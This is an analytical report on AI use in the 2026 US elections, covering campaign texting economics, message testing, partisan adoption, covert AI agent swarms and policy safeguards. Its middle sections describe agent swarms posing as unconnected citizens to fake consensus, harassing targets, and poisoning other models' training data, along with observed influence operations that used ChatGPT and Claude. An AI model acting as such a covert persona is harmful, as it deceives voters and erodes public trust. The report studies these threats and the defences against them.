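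The cost per extra voter rises as a campaign spends more. The median competitive House campaign raised $5 million in 2024, according to a Democratic campaign guide quoted in *The Democrats Who Weren't Supposed to Win* (Sifry, 2026). If AI increased that by 10%, the campaign would have another $500,000. At the 2018 programme's cost of about 22 cents per person, that would pay to text more than two million people, roughly three times the population of a House district. The campaign would have to use more expensive methods or text the same people repeatedly, at a higher cost per extra voter, as in Georgia's 2018 run-off.

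The evidence of falling returns is weaker for television. This matters because campaigns spend two-thirds to three-quarters of their budgets on paid media, according to the same campaign guide.

Comparing what candidates spent with how they did is a poor way to measure what campaign money achieves. The comparison can overstate the effect of money because donors prefer candidates who look likely to win, and can understate it because incumbents tend to raise more when they are in trouble.

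Some candidates won in the 2026 midterms after spending little. Lakesha Womack had spent only $55,000 by mid-October and won North Carolina's 14th district by 6,400 votes, against an incumbent who had spent nearly $2 million. Victoria Broderick had spent $90,000 and won Tennessee's 4th by a few hundred votes. Sifry counts eleven Democrats who won in Republican territory after spending less than $1 million by mid-October. But the country swung strongly to the Democrats that year, and the list leaves out low-spending campaigns that lost.

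Broderick's narrow win also shows why more money isn't always enough. At $107 per net vote, her opponent could have reversed a 400-vote defeat for about $43,000. But most forecasters rated the seat solidly Republican, so few people would have seen a reason to spend it.

### Early money

An unknown candidate probably gains more from early money than a famous one. Voters have more to learn about an unknown candidate. The campaign can use the money to find donors who will give again, hire staff, or pay for research to use for the rest of the race. A visible sum in the bank may also convince other donors and party groups that the candidate has a chance.

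Spending early money on persuasion is less promising. Rick Perry's early television ads lost their effect within a week, and an unknown candidate's ads may fade just as fast. The case for early money is therefore strongest when it buys something that lasts, such as a list of supporters with working phone numbers. If AI lets a newcomer start fundraising before the campaign has money to hire anyone, that could matter more than the same help in October, although no trial described here has tested this.

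### Drafting and opponent research

Voters don't see most of the AI use in campaigns. *A New Survey Reveals How Campaign Pros Are Actually Using AI* (Greenwood, 2026) found that 77% of the 68 campaign professionals surveyed used AI to increase production, and about two-thirds used it for research and news monitoring.

The software costs campaigns little. Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026) quotes a Washington Post analysis of campaign finance disclosures, in which the Republican National Committee was OpenAI's largest political customer, at roughly $9,700. Consultants told the Post that the disclosures understate how many candidates use such tools.

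The votes gained depend on what staff do with the time they save. Suppose one person spends 20 hours a week writing appeals for 30 weeks, and AI saves a third of that time, or 200 hours. At five doorstep conversations an hour, that person could have 1,000 conversations, which would produce about 30 extra voters in a general election. If the campaign instead cut the hours and spent the $6,000 saved in wages on texts, at $107 per net vote, it would gain about 56 net votes. Either gain is small but could decide some state legislative races.

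Larger firms may gain more than smaller ones. In the AAPC survey, 49% of consultants at firms with more than 25 employees had tried AI agents, compared with 33% at firms with five or fewer. The larger firms were also about four times as likely to pay for enterprise or custom AI tools. A one-person campaign may save a greater share of its time, but it has nobody whose job is to set up the tools or check their output.

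Opponent research can affect votes more directly. Schneier on Security describes RivalMind AI, which automatically compiles dossiers on candidates. For such research to change votes, it has to uncover something voters care about but don't know, as an abortion-rights group's research did in Oregon's 2008 Senate race.

AI can read a little-known legislator's votes and old speeches much faster than a researcher can. But 66% of consultants in the AAPC survey reported problems with the accuracy or reliability of AI output. A campaign that publishes a false accusation may do more harm to its own candidate than to the rival, so someone still has to check the findings.

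### Picking the best of several messages

Testing lets a campaign find a good message without knowing in advance why it works. Barack Obama's 2012 campaign tried 12 to 18 versions of nearly every email on part of its list before sending one to the rest, its email director told Michigan Public (2015). Campaigns more often showed possible ads to a small focus group and then followed their instincts. *Deep data—and big money—are driving a new era in political advertising* (Lempinen, 2024) reports a study co-authored at the University of California, Berkeley, which found that even experienced consultants don't reliably know what works.

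Suppose a campaign has ten ads that raise support by 0.7 points on average, as in the 2016 ad experiments, and that their true effects have a standard deviation of 1 point. An ad picked by instinct would gain about 0.7 points if instinct is no better than chance, while the best ad would typically gain about 2.2.

The campaign sees only test results, which differ from the true effects by chance. If it shows each ad to 2,500 people, a mediocre ad will sometimes come first. The ad with the best result will have a true effect of about 1.8 points on average, still more than twice the gain from guessing. Its test result will overstate that effect, averaging about 2.9 points.

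AI makes it easy to write 100 ads instead of ten, but the extra ads don't help if the number of test participants stays the same. The figures in the table are based on an assumed 25,000 participants in every test.

| Ads tested | People who see each ad | Average true effect of the chosen ad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no comparison) | — | 0.7 points |
| 5 | 5,000 | 1.6 points |
| 10 | 2,500 | 1.8 points |
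| 100 | 250 | 1.5 points |

The best of 100 ads is better than the best of ten, but a campaign that tests each ad on only 250 people often fails to find it. At $1 per participant, the test costs $25,000, nearly half of what Womack had spent by mid-October. The gain could also be smaller than in this example. The estimate of variation between ads from the 2016 experiments was twice as large as the one used here, but chance could explain all of that variation. If ads all work equally well, the campaign gains nothing by testing them.

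Fundraising emails are easier to test because the campaign can count donations, but the campaign still needs a long email list. If one recipient in 1,000 donates and a campaign sends each of 12 versions to 5,000 people, each version will bring in about five donations. One version could easily get eight and another two by chance. Obama's campaign had a list long enough to avoid this problem, but most local candidates don't have one.

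### Simulated voters

Polling simulated voters, as Republican strategists were doing, seems to avoid the cost of participants. Aaru, one tool for this, also predicts how people will respond to ads. Users told Axios that it represents local electorates well and is much faster and cheaper than ordinary polling, but these customer accounts don't show how often its predictions were right.

The simulation doesn't have to be very accurate to help choose ads. Its usefulness depends on the correlation between its scores and the ads' true effects, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. In the example above, a simulation could score all 100 ads at little cost. With a correlation of 0.2, the top-scoring ad would have a true effect of about 1.2 points on average. At about 0.43, using the simulation would work as well as testing ten ads on 25,000 people, and at zero it would work no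 better than picking an ad at random.

A campaign could therefore use simulated voters to narrow 100 drafts to 10, then test those on real people. Simulated voters may also help staff notice confusing wording or prepare for likely objections.

Simulations can't replace a final test on real voters, because only real voters can show whether a prediction was right. For example, a model built from existing opinion data might have missed the racial split that surprised Working America in North Carolina.

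Simulated polls can't fully replace ordinary ones either. Users of MiroFish, another simulation tool, load polling data and news stories into it before asking for predictions. If campaigns stopped polling real people, these predictions would depend on increasingly old polls. Asking 10,000 simulated voters instead of 1,000 wouldn't fix this, because they would all share the model's errors.

### The gap between the parties

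Republican consultants adopted AI earlier, but Democratic use grew just as fast. In the AAPC surveys, daily use rose from 44% to 64% among Republicans between spring 2025 and March 2026, and from 28% to 49% among Democrats. The gap went from 16 points to 15, a change far too small to interpret with only about 100 people from each party. Schneier on Security's *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections* predicted in October 2025 that the gap would widen until mainly one party used AI, but this had not happened by March 2026.

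The gap also depends on the task. Anchor Change's *The partisan divide in campaign AI use* breaks down the survey of 68 professionals by party:

| Use of AI | Republicans | Democrats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generating images, video or audio | 61% | 25% |
| Ad creative | 68% | 39% |
| Drafting emails, fundraising copy and speeches | 71% | 50% |
| Research, opposition and issue briefs | 58% | 68% |

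The sample had about 30 people from each party, so only the largest of these differences is much bigger than chance would produce. The Democrats' lead in research amounts to about three people, but it seems fairly clear that Republicans were more willing to generate content.

Part of the reason is political. The Republican strategist Eric Wilson told NPR that concerns about AI's environmental footprint and its effects on workers and unions matter more to Democrats. The Democratic National Committee barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude, though it allowed Gemini for coding, data analysis and other tasks. The Republicans' Senate campaign committee was using AI to find new small donors as well as to make ads.

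The AAPC figures stop in March, so they can't show whether the gap in daily use narrowed by November. The gap in ads was still wide in late October, when Political Wire's *Democrats Are Betting GOP’s AI Ads Will Backfire* (2026) quoted a Washington Post report that Republicans were "going all in" on AI ads while Democrats shunned them. But Democrats were using AI to text voters, some despite misgivings, including Ace Parsi in West Virginia. After the election, National Journal interviewed nearly a dozen strategists for *The AI arms race that could define 2028* (2026). Most said that Republicans had adopted AI earlier, though several Democrats argued that their party had been more judicious.

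Democrats may have an advantage in developing new tools. Higher Ground Labs reports investing $50 million since 2017, while Startup Caucus, a Republican counterpart, had announced one investment of $50,000 since 2022, according to Schneier on Security. In the Anchor Change survey, 86% of Democrats thought AI would be essential to staying competitive within two election cycles, compared with 65% of Republicans. If Democrats act on that view, the gap between the parties could close before 2028.

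## Covert agent swarms and false consensus

Campaigns that text voters or ask for donations usually do so in their own name. A covert operation can instead have many AI agents pose as unconnected citizens, so that voters think they are hearing what other people believe. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, argue that such agent swarms could shift public opinion by faking agreement. The article, a policy piece in *Science*, reports no experiment and presents the harms as possibilities that depend partly on how platforms are designed and governed.

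### How a swarm differs from a bot network

Older bot networks repeat the same content on a rigid schedule so that a platform's algorithms treat it as popular and show it to more people. Staff write the scripts and change them by hand. Schroeder and colleagues define a swarm as a group of AI agents that each have a persistent identity and memory. The agents pursue a shared goal but vary what they write, adjust to people's reactions, can work across platforms and need little human supervision.

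This would ease two limits on older operations. Staff can maintain only so many convincing personas, and fake accounts often behave so much alike that platforms catch them. Schroeder and colleagues also expect agents to test huge numbers of messages and keep the most effective ones. That advantage is less certain, because agents can see which posts people like or share but not how those people vote.

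Russia's Internet Research Agency ran the best-known older operation, on Twitter in 2016. Schroeder and colleagues cite a 2023 observational study by Eady and colleagues, who detected no effect on opinions or turnout and found that 1% of users saw 70% of the agency's content.

To see why that concentration matters, suppose a million voters use a platform and a swarm's posts get ten million views. If exposure follows the 2016 pattern, 10,000 people see about 700 posts each and everyone else sees about three. In the 2020 field experiment on anti-Trump advertising, an average of 754 ad impressions changed turnout among either side's supporters by at most 0.4 percentage points, or 40 votes among 10,000 people.

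An effect on the other 990,000 people is harder to rule out. If seeing three posts per person shifted their vote by 0.1 percentage points, about 990 people would change their vote. A survey experiment would need nearly four million people in each group to detect an effect that small reliably. The 2016 result therefore counts against large effects but can't exclude one that would decide a close race. There is also no evidence that three posts from strangers would shift votes by even 0.1 points.

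Schroeder and colleagues blame the agency's results partly on the cost and slowness of human labour. They add that the agency wanted to spread distrust, which a study of opinions and turnout may miss. Cheaper labour produces more posts, but those posts could still reach mostly the same few people.

### Faking a majority

Synthetic consensus is the false impression, created by many fake accounts, that most people hold a view. The Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy* calls it the main danger. In the proposed sequence, agents express the same view in communities that otherwise have little in common. Readers then conclude that the view is widely shared, move towards it and repeat it to others.

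A thousand accounts under one operator provide no more evidence for a claim than one account does. Readers mistake the accounts for independent people who had each reached the same conclusion separately, and whose agreement would be some evidence that it is right.

Experiments with human participants support parts of this sequence. *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) describes an experiment in which randomly chosen new comments on a news-discussion site each received one fake up-vote. Those comments ended up with ratings about 25% higher on average than unaltered comments. A single fake vote can therefore influence real users, although approving of a comment is much easier than changing one's politics.

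Centola and colleagues (2018), whose work Schroeder and colleagues cite, had small online groups settle on a name for a pictured face. They then added people who all insisted on a different name. Once those people made up about a quarter of a group, the others usually switched. But participants earned money by matching one another and had no reason to prefer either name, whereas voters usually have a preference and gain nothing by agreeing with strangers.

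Only one of these experiments measured voting. On the day of the 2010 US midterms, Bond and colleagues showed millions of Facebook users the faces of friends who had reported voting. This raised turnout by about 0.4 percentage points compared with showing no message (*A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, 2012). A similar message without the friends' faces had no detectable effect. Other people's behavior can evidently affect turnout, but this effect came from seeing that friends had voted, and the agents in a swarm would be strangers to the voters they target.

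None of the three experiments used AI agents or measured which candidate people chose. A false majority would also be hard to maintain in a presidential race, where voters constantly see polls showing that the country is split. It seems more plausible for a ballot measure or a local dispute that nobody polls. In a crowded primary, agents might make a candidate look doomed, and supporters who don't want to waste their vote might switch to someone else.

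### Joining communities and earning trust

Schroeder and colleagues expect agents to find receptive communities, join them and write like their members. Tailoring arguments to individuals added little in the chatbot experiments, so any large gain would probably have to come from trust that agents build over months.

The 2024 experiment with social media creators is the best evidence here that such trust matters. Chmel and colleagues compared creators who mostly discussed politics with creators who rarely did. Both kinds moved followers' policy views by similar amounts, although the less political creators made far fewer political videos. Participants also rated the less political creators as more informative and trustworthy, and persuasion was strongest among people who felt connected to the creators they followed. Similar political messages that the researchers sent by text and email generally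 had smaller effects.

Some of the influence lasted beyond the election. In January, people the researchers had paid to follow progressive creators still favoured liberal over conservative causes in their donations by about 10 percentage points more than the control groups did.

But participants who were merely recommended the same creators, without payment, watched only modestly more of their videos. A swarm can't pay people for their attention, so this unpaid group is the closer comparison. The creators were also real people whom viewers could see and hear. Agents have the advantage of being able to hold a long conversation with every follower, but this experiment can't show how much trust that would earn.

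### Harassment

Reach hardly matters for harassment, because the intended audience may be one person. Schroeder and colleagues warn that thousands of agents could target a politician or journalist with abuse that looks spontaneous and adapts to the victim's replies. The victim may leave public life before anyone discovers that the critics were fake.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) gives some evidence about harassment by human operators. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked the model to edit status reports on campaigns against dissidents. The reports described mass abuse, a fake obituary and false complaints meant to get accounts suspended. According to the user, some dissidents became less active or gave up. OpenAI could not confirm every claim, and three of the targeted accounts were still active at the end of November 2025.

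Harassment that drives a candidate out of a race can change the result without changing any voter's mind. A local contest with two candidates and one reporter seems especially vulnerable. But most of the targets OpenAI describes were dissidents, and hundreds of staff worked on the harassment campaigns, so these cases suggest that harassment may work but don't show that AI agents have used it to decide an election.

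### Planting material for other AI models

A swarm can also produce text for AI models to learn from. Schroeder and colleagues point to the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. They infer that the articles are meant to be picked up by the programs that collect training data. Future models could then learn false stories. Their inference about the network's purpose doesn't show how much the material has changed any model's answers.

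Chatbots that search the web can pick up false claims much sooner. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video falsely accused the Democratic Senate nominee James Talarico of misconduct. Jessica Brandt reports in the Council on Foreign Relations article *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* that the video was linked to Russia and probably AI-generated, and that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its false claims. Her article appeared less than two weeks after the video, so the tools almost certainly found the claims online rather than in their training data.

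Brandt argues that a chatbot can give such claims more credibility than a social media post could. This is plausible, because the user asked the question and may not know where the answer came from. But the claim can change a vote only if it reaches an undecided voter who asks about that candidate and believes the answer. Only 8% of American adults told Pew that they used chatbots for election information. This case also didn't require a swarm, since one video was apparently enough.

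### Loss of trust

People who learn that much online speech is fake may stop trusting any of it. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some operators would welcome exposure because it makes everyone else look suspect. People would accuse real users of being bots, and some would retreat to private groups or pay attention only to famous accounts. That would harm public debate, but it would also shrink the swarm's audience.

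In the most serious version, agents spread doubt about election officials and courts for long enough that voters might accept a postponed election or a refusal to recognise the result. The net-vote calculations used so far don't cover this, because they assume that the authorities count the votes and a losing incumbent leaves office.

Distrust has a less predictable effect on who wins, because an operator benefits only by discouraging one side more than the other. The chatbots in the American election experiment failed to do that.

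### What observed operations achieved

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes likely fake accounts that complained about data centres and tariffs. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes posts that promoted a supposed think tank, the International Burke Institute. The institute's website claimed to have world-famous experts, but 34 of the 36 articles that OpenAI checked were copied from elsewhere.

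Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes the operation most like a swarm. A commercial influence service used Claude to write posts and to decide when its fake accounts would comment, like or share. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the service ran more than 100 personas.

| Operation | Output | Audience | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese "cyber special operations" | Over 50,000 posts from one unit | Fewer than 150 posts got over 300 shares or comments | OpenAI, February 2026 |
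| Attack on Japan's prime minister | Memes and videos | At most 108 views for a meme on one art site and 4 for a YouTube video | OpenAI, February 2026 |
| Content linked to Rybar, a Russian network | Seven tweets from one prompt, six of them found online | From 57 to over 150,000 views each | OpenAI, February 2026 |
| Pro-Russian pages about Africa | Posts and long articles | About 3,000 followers for one page, almost none for three others | OpenAI, February 2026 |
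| Data centres and tariffs | Comments and cartoons | Little or no engagement for most posts | OpenAI, June 2026 |
| International Burke Institute | Posts and replies | Few views per post, but 10,000 to 20,000 followers for typical Telegram channels | OpenAI, August 2026 |
| Influence service using Claude | Over 100 personas | Contact with tens of thousands of real accounts, but nothing went viral | Infosecurity Magazine |

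None of these figures measures an effect on votes, and several of the operations were not about elections. "Contact" in the last row may mean only that a fake account liked someone's post.

The Rybar tweets are the most informative case. One prompt produced all of them, so differences in the writing are unlikely to explain why one got over 2,600 times as many views as another. The account with the most views had over 600,000 followers, and the one with the fewest views had 827. AI made the tweets nearly free to produce, but it did not give the accounts their followers.

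OpenAI rates how far operations spread on a scale from 1 to 6. Its two highest-rated cases in February, one about Africa and one about Argentina, reached the low end of category 4 because real news sites ran their articles. Their social media posts, which were meant to look like they came from many different people, attracted little attention.

The record has large gaps. An AI company can most easily see operations that use its own models, and the best-hidden operations are the least likely to appear in its reports. *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence* (Tisler, 2026) describes these threat reports as offering only a glimpse of foreign tactics. OpenAI also had an interest in the June case, since it builds data centres and some of the accounts attacked the company itself. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that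 cooperation between the federal government, states and companies was also weakening before the midterms.

Drozdiak (2026) reports in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* that people familiar with US intelligence described Russia as the most aggressive country online, with China and Iran also active. Officials worried that these countries would use AI to plan large campaigns against the midterms, but in October it wasn't clear that they were doing so.

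There are also signs of greater ambition. In *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, Gary Marcus, one of Schroeder's co-authors, points to documents that describe GoLaxy, a system that collects data on people and creates AI personas for large operations. Such documents can show what someone set out to build, but not whether it influenced anybody.

Most of these operations depended on people to choose the themes, write the prompts or manage the accounts, so they are weak evidence of how a fully autonomous swarm would perform.

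### The sceptics' case

Simon and Altay (2025) argue in *Don't Panic Yet* that predictions about AI and elections repeat an old pattern of panic over new technology. They reviewed the 2023 and 2024 elections and concluded that AI mattered much less than familiar causes, such as politicians' willingness to lie. Voters have long-standing loyalties, and an operator has to compete for their attention with everything else they could be reading.

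Simon and Altay also respond to the argument that repeated messages will persuade people even if single messages don't. In laboratory experiments, people are more likely to believe a claim they have seen before. But when researchers repeated false statements by Donald Trump, Republicans believed them more and Democrats believed them less. The effect of repetition disappeared when people distrusted the source or thought the information around them was of poor quality. If this is right, a swarm that makes a platform seem full of fakes could make its own messages less persuasive.

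People show little sign of being generally gullible. An analysis covering more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries found that people distinguish true news from false news well, and that they more often err by doubting true news than by believing false news. This is reassuring about persuasion but less so about trust, because a swarm could make people doubt true news even more.

In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Felix Simon argues that AI could damage democracy mainly through careless use by governments, politicians and news organisations, which could make citizens trust them less. He and Schroeder's group both worry about trust, but they disagree about whether covert persuasion is likely to add much to the problem.

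The elections that Simon and Altay reviewed took place before AI agents could run accounts with much independence. Effects of a fraction of a percentage point could also have occurred in 2024 without causing a visible disaster. Their case is strongest against the claim that fake content easily changes large numbers of votes. Neither the field experiments nor the observed operations support that claim.

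### Changing the whole environment

Defenders of the swarm argument can reply that the sceptics rely on the wrong kind of experiment. Andrea Baronchelli, another of Schroeder's co-authors, says in *AI swarms could fake public consensus, quietly distort democracy* (City St George's) that the risk is shifting from persuading people to manipulating what they think is normal.

If a swarm changes what journalists cover or what neighbours talk about, it affects both the treated and control groups in a field experiment. The experiment could then find no difference between the groups even though views had changed in both. The same problem affects an experiment that Simon and Altay cite, because its participants still lived among people who had seen political ads. Researchers removed those ads from participants' Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and found no effect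 on turnout or views of the candidates.

The creators experiment provides slight evidence that the wider environment matters. The payments raised participants' overall social media use by about 10%. Chmel and colleagues think this is the most likely reason that the group following non-political creators moved to the right, since right-leaning content was doing well on the platforms at the time. If they are right, ordinary feeds can move people's opinions even if they don't choose to follow political accounts. But much of that content presumably came from real people with large followings, which most fake accounts lack.

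The reply explains how an effect could escape detection but gives no evidence that one exists. Without a way to test it, every null result would be compatible with a powerful swarm.

### Evidence that could settle it

One useful experiment would separate the effect of apparent agreement from the effect of the arguments. Volunteers could use a test social network for several weeks, where everyone would see the same 20 messages in favour of a policy. One group would see all 20 come from a single account, while the other would see them come from 20 accounts that seemed unconnected. If support for the policy rose more in the second group, the difference would be due to the apparent agreement, because both groups would have read the same arguments.

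Researchers would have to randomise whole communities instead of individuals, because the theory predicts that real members will repeat what the agents post. They would also need to ask participants what they believed and what they thought most people believed. If only their estimates of what most people believed changed, that would support the sceptics. At the end, the researchers could reveal which accounts were fake and measure whether the effect disappeared.

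Volunteers who know they are in an experiment may be more suspicious than ordinary users, so researchers would also need data from real platforms. Suppose a platform discovered a swarm and removed it from some communities a few weeks before others, for reasons unrelated to their politics. Researchers could survey both sets of communities during the gap. If Schroeder and colleagues are right, in the communities where the swarm had been removed, people's estimates of majority opinion should shift back first, and then their own views.

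Platforms could help by publishing how many real people saw a swarm's posts and how often. If 1% of users still account for most of the exposure, as in 2016, the swarm is just a cheaper version of an old kind of operation. If exposure is much more even, the 2016 result is a poor guide, and very small effects on very many people are harder to dismiss.

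## Which safeguards the evidence supports

Governments, phone companies, AI companies and social media platforms can all adopt safeguards to limit AI agents' influence on votes. Researchers have tested few of these safeguards, and the trials here measured opinions rather than votes. The safeguard with the best experimental support is a short warning that an AI may be trying to persuade the reader. The strictest US rule applies to phone calls and does not cover most AI texting.

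### The New Hampshire robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in which a voice like Joe Biden's told them to "save your vote" for November. The *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the US phone regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), describes how Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script, paid $150 for the fake voice and sent the recording to a list of likely Democratic voters. The 9,581 calls appeared to come from the phone number of a former state party chair, who was helping to run a campaign for Biden in the same primary.

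Phone law produced penalties for Kramer's robocalls, while the criminal charges failed. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million, or about $626 per call, for the false caller ID. The calls would have broken the same law if a human impressionist had recorded them. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million, according to WBUR (2024). A jury acquitted Kramer of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate, according to the Associated Press's *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (2025).

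### Consent for calls and texts

The FCC ruled on AI voices 18 days after the calls. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 already restricted calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) confirms that this phrase includes AI-generated voices. Callers who use them need the recipient's prior consent, except in an emergency or under an exemption, and must state at the start who is responsible for the call. The ruling makes no exception for AI that can hold a conversation like a live caller. State attorneys general can also sue over violations.

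The ruling does not ban AI voices or require consent for AI-written text, as the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2024) points out. Under the FCC's guide for political campaigns, campaigns need consent to send texts with an autodialler, a machine that dials numbers automatically, but not to send them manually.

| Contact from a campaign | Prior consent needed? |
| --- | --- |
| AI or recorded voice to a mobile phone | Yes |
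| AI or recorded voice to a landline | Generally not, within limits on the number of calls |
| Text sent with an autodialler | Yes |
| Text sent manually | No |

A campaign's legal duty to get consent can depend on whether a person or the AI sends the first text. If a volunteer presses "send" and an agent handles the replies, the campaign needs no consent. If the agent sends the first text, the campaign needs consent only if the agent's software counts as an autodialler. The Supreme Court narrowed the definition of that term in 2021, and most modern texting systems probably fall outside it.

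Campaigns can also get consent fairly easily. *What Political Callers and Texters Need to Know about the TCPA* explains that giving a campaign a phone number generally counts as consent to the campaign's automated calls and texts. A candidate who has many past supporters' phone numbers can therefore call many more people with an AI voice than a newcomer can.

The ruling may also carry less weight in court than it did in 2024. Federal district courts have not had to follow the FCC's reading of the robocall law since a 2025 Supreme Court decision, according to Duane Morris' *The Fifth Circuit Green Lights Oral Consent Under The TCPA* (2026). A judge could decide that an AI voice isn't "artificial", but this seems unlikely because a federal appeals court had already described AI-generated voices as artificial in 2023.

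Mobile carriers also require organisations to register before they send texts in bulk. Registration helps carriers trace and block senders, but it doesn't show voters who is texting them or whether an AI is involved.

### The request to drop consent

On 31 August 2026 the conservative group Club for Growth asked the FCC to let political callers use recorded or AI voices on mobile phones without consent. Its proposal would limit the number of calls and let people opt out, according to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026). Reuters' *US agency considers allowing new AI political robocalls before election* (2026) reports that the group's president wanted political speech treated the same as calls about package deliveries and bank accounts. The group also argued that the change would help campaigns reach voters in more languages and make polls more accurate.

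Opponents of the request included FCC commissioner Anna Gomez and several consumer groups. Rouzer (2026), in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, warned of more unwanted calls and more imitations of familiar voices. Some laws against deceiving or intimidating voters would still have applied. But Swenson (2026), in *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*, reported that Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology argued that granting the request could weaken a major deterrent to bad actors.

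Public comment closed on 19 October. EconoTimes' *Schumer Urges FCC to Reject AI Political Calls as Comment Period Closes* (2026) reports that an FCC spokesperson said the agency had no plans to issue an order. The request was still pending two weeks before the election.

The evidence supports keeping the consent rule. It blocks ordinary reminders to vote as well as calls that fake Biden's voice, but campaigns lose little, because a plain text message raises turnout about as much as a volunteer's phone call and doesn't need an AI voice. If the FCC dropped the rule, every campaign could call every mobile phone, and people would presumably answer fewer calls from anyone.

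### Telling voters that they are texting with an AI

Campaigns in California and North Dakota must disclose in their first message if the recipient is talking to a virtual assistant, NPR reports. In the summer of 2026, New Jersey was considering a rule that would make campaigns disclose when they use generative AI to provide election information. The European Union's AI Act has a broader rule. Since August 2026, companies have had to design AI systems that talk to people so that users know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious.

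Laws on campaign ads are more common but mostly don't apply to a texting agent. At least 29 US states restrict AI in such ads, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026). Most of these laws only require a label when an ad shows a candidate doing or saying something they didn't. Many apply only in the last 60 or 90 days before an election, or only to material meant to harm a candidate.

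Disclosing that an agent is an AI takes a campaign one line of text, but it probably doesn't make the agent much less persuasive. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues found in a 2025 survey experiment that telling Americans an AI had written a policy message had no detectable effect on how much the message changed their views. The Wisconsin agent introduced itself as a virtual assistant and still got over 10,000 replies. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that people disapprove of AI outreach but did not find that they are less willing to take part in it.

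Labels on video may work differently. FiftyPlusOne describes a study by the foundation of the political consultants' association, in which researchers added AI disclaimers to both real and fake videos. Viewers paid closer attention to videos with a noticeable disclaimer but were less receptive to the message. If they also trusted the real videos less, careless labeling would hurt honest campaigns too.

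Disclosure is useful even if it doesn't change how persuasive a message is. A voter who knows the sender is a program can decide not to reply, or can check a surprising answer before acting on it. Disclosure rules also help enforcement, because it is much easier to prove that an agent lied about being human than that a particular argument misled somebody.

### What a warning adds to a label

A warning can go beyond a label that identifies the writer as an AI by explaining that someone may have told the AI to change the reader's mind, and this explanation seems to make a large difference. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested such a warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans.

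Participants rated their views on a political topic, held at least three exchanges with a chatbot instructed to shift those views, and rated them again. Before the conversation, some participants, chosen at random, read a short paragraph explaining that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, may present only one side of an issue, and can be prompted "to persuade or manipulate".

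Without the warning, views moved by an average of 8.4 points on a 100-point scale. The warning cut that movement by 48% (interval 37% to 59%). In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing with GPT-4.1, and the warning reduced persuasion by 1.8 points. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 topics with Grok 4.5, and the same warning reduced persuasion by 3.2 points, though the interval for that estimate alone narrowly includes zero. Some participants in the second experiment were also told which side the chatbot would argue for, but this made no detectable difference, so a general warning may be enough.

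The warning did not detectably reduce trust in generative AI. But Orchinik and Rand did not test whether it helped people tell good arguments from bad ones. The warning may make people resist both, which would also make an agent less persuasive when it gave accurate information about a little-known candidate.

A warning would have a modest effect on votes. The American election experiment implied roughly 50 to 80 net votes per 10,000 conversations, and a warning that halved persuasion would reduce that to between 25 and 40. However, participants in that experiment already knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, so a warning might have less effect. Orchinik and Rand also measured opinions straight after the conversation and did not test persuasion about candidates.

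Campaigns have no reason to send such a warning voluntarily. A state could require it in the first message, as California and North Dakota require disclosure, but the warning is a paragraph long, which is longer than most campaign texts. A shorter version, such as "This is an AI that the campaign has told to persuade you", would fit, but it would have to be tested separately.

### Answering for what an agent writes

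Bayar warns that an agent can give a voter false information or promise something the candidate has never supported. Bode and Groome report that when Kevin Greene of Princeton University audited general chatbots, their answers about how, when and where to vote were accurate about 92 to 95% of the time. If a campaign's agent were equally accurate and answered one such question in each of 10,000 conversations, it would give about 500 to 800 wrong answers.

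The chatbots in the audit did worse in Spanish than in English or Chinese. Vendors advertise that agents can reply in any language, so the voters who are supposed to benefit most could get the worst answers.

The simplest rule would make the campaign responsible for whatever its agent writes, as it is for a leaflet it has approved. The campaign chooses both the vendor and the approved material, and a voter can't tell whether the vendor or the material caused an error. The rule would need a record of the conversations. Vendors already keep one, since they sell campaigns summaries of what voters ask, so storing it until after the election should cost little. The main risk is to privacy, because voters may reveal their health or immigration status in a text.

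Responsibility should also include a duty to correct errors. When a campaign discovers that its agent gave the wrong deadline, it can find everyone who received that answer and text them the right one within minutes, which it could not do if canvassers had made the same mistake on doorsteps. If a campaign breaks a promise its agent made, voters have little remedy beyond publicity, just as when a candidate breaks a promise made in person.

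### Limits set by AI companies

AI companies can deny campaigns access to their models or remove accounts that misuse them. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 barred political campaigning and election interference. Anthropic's policies of September 2025 were narrower, barring deceptive election uses and the targeting of voters. Outsiders can't easily tell what these rules prevent. In 2026 the Republican National Committee was OpenAI's largest political customer, and a California congressional campaign connected its field data to Claude. Neither necessarily broke the rules, since the companies may allow a campaign to draft internal documents or search its own records.

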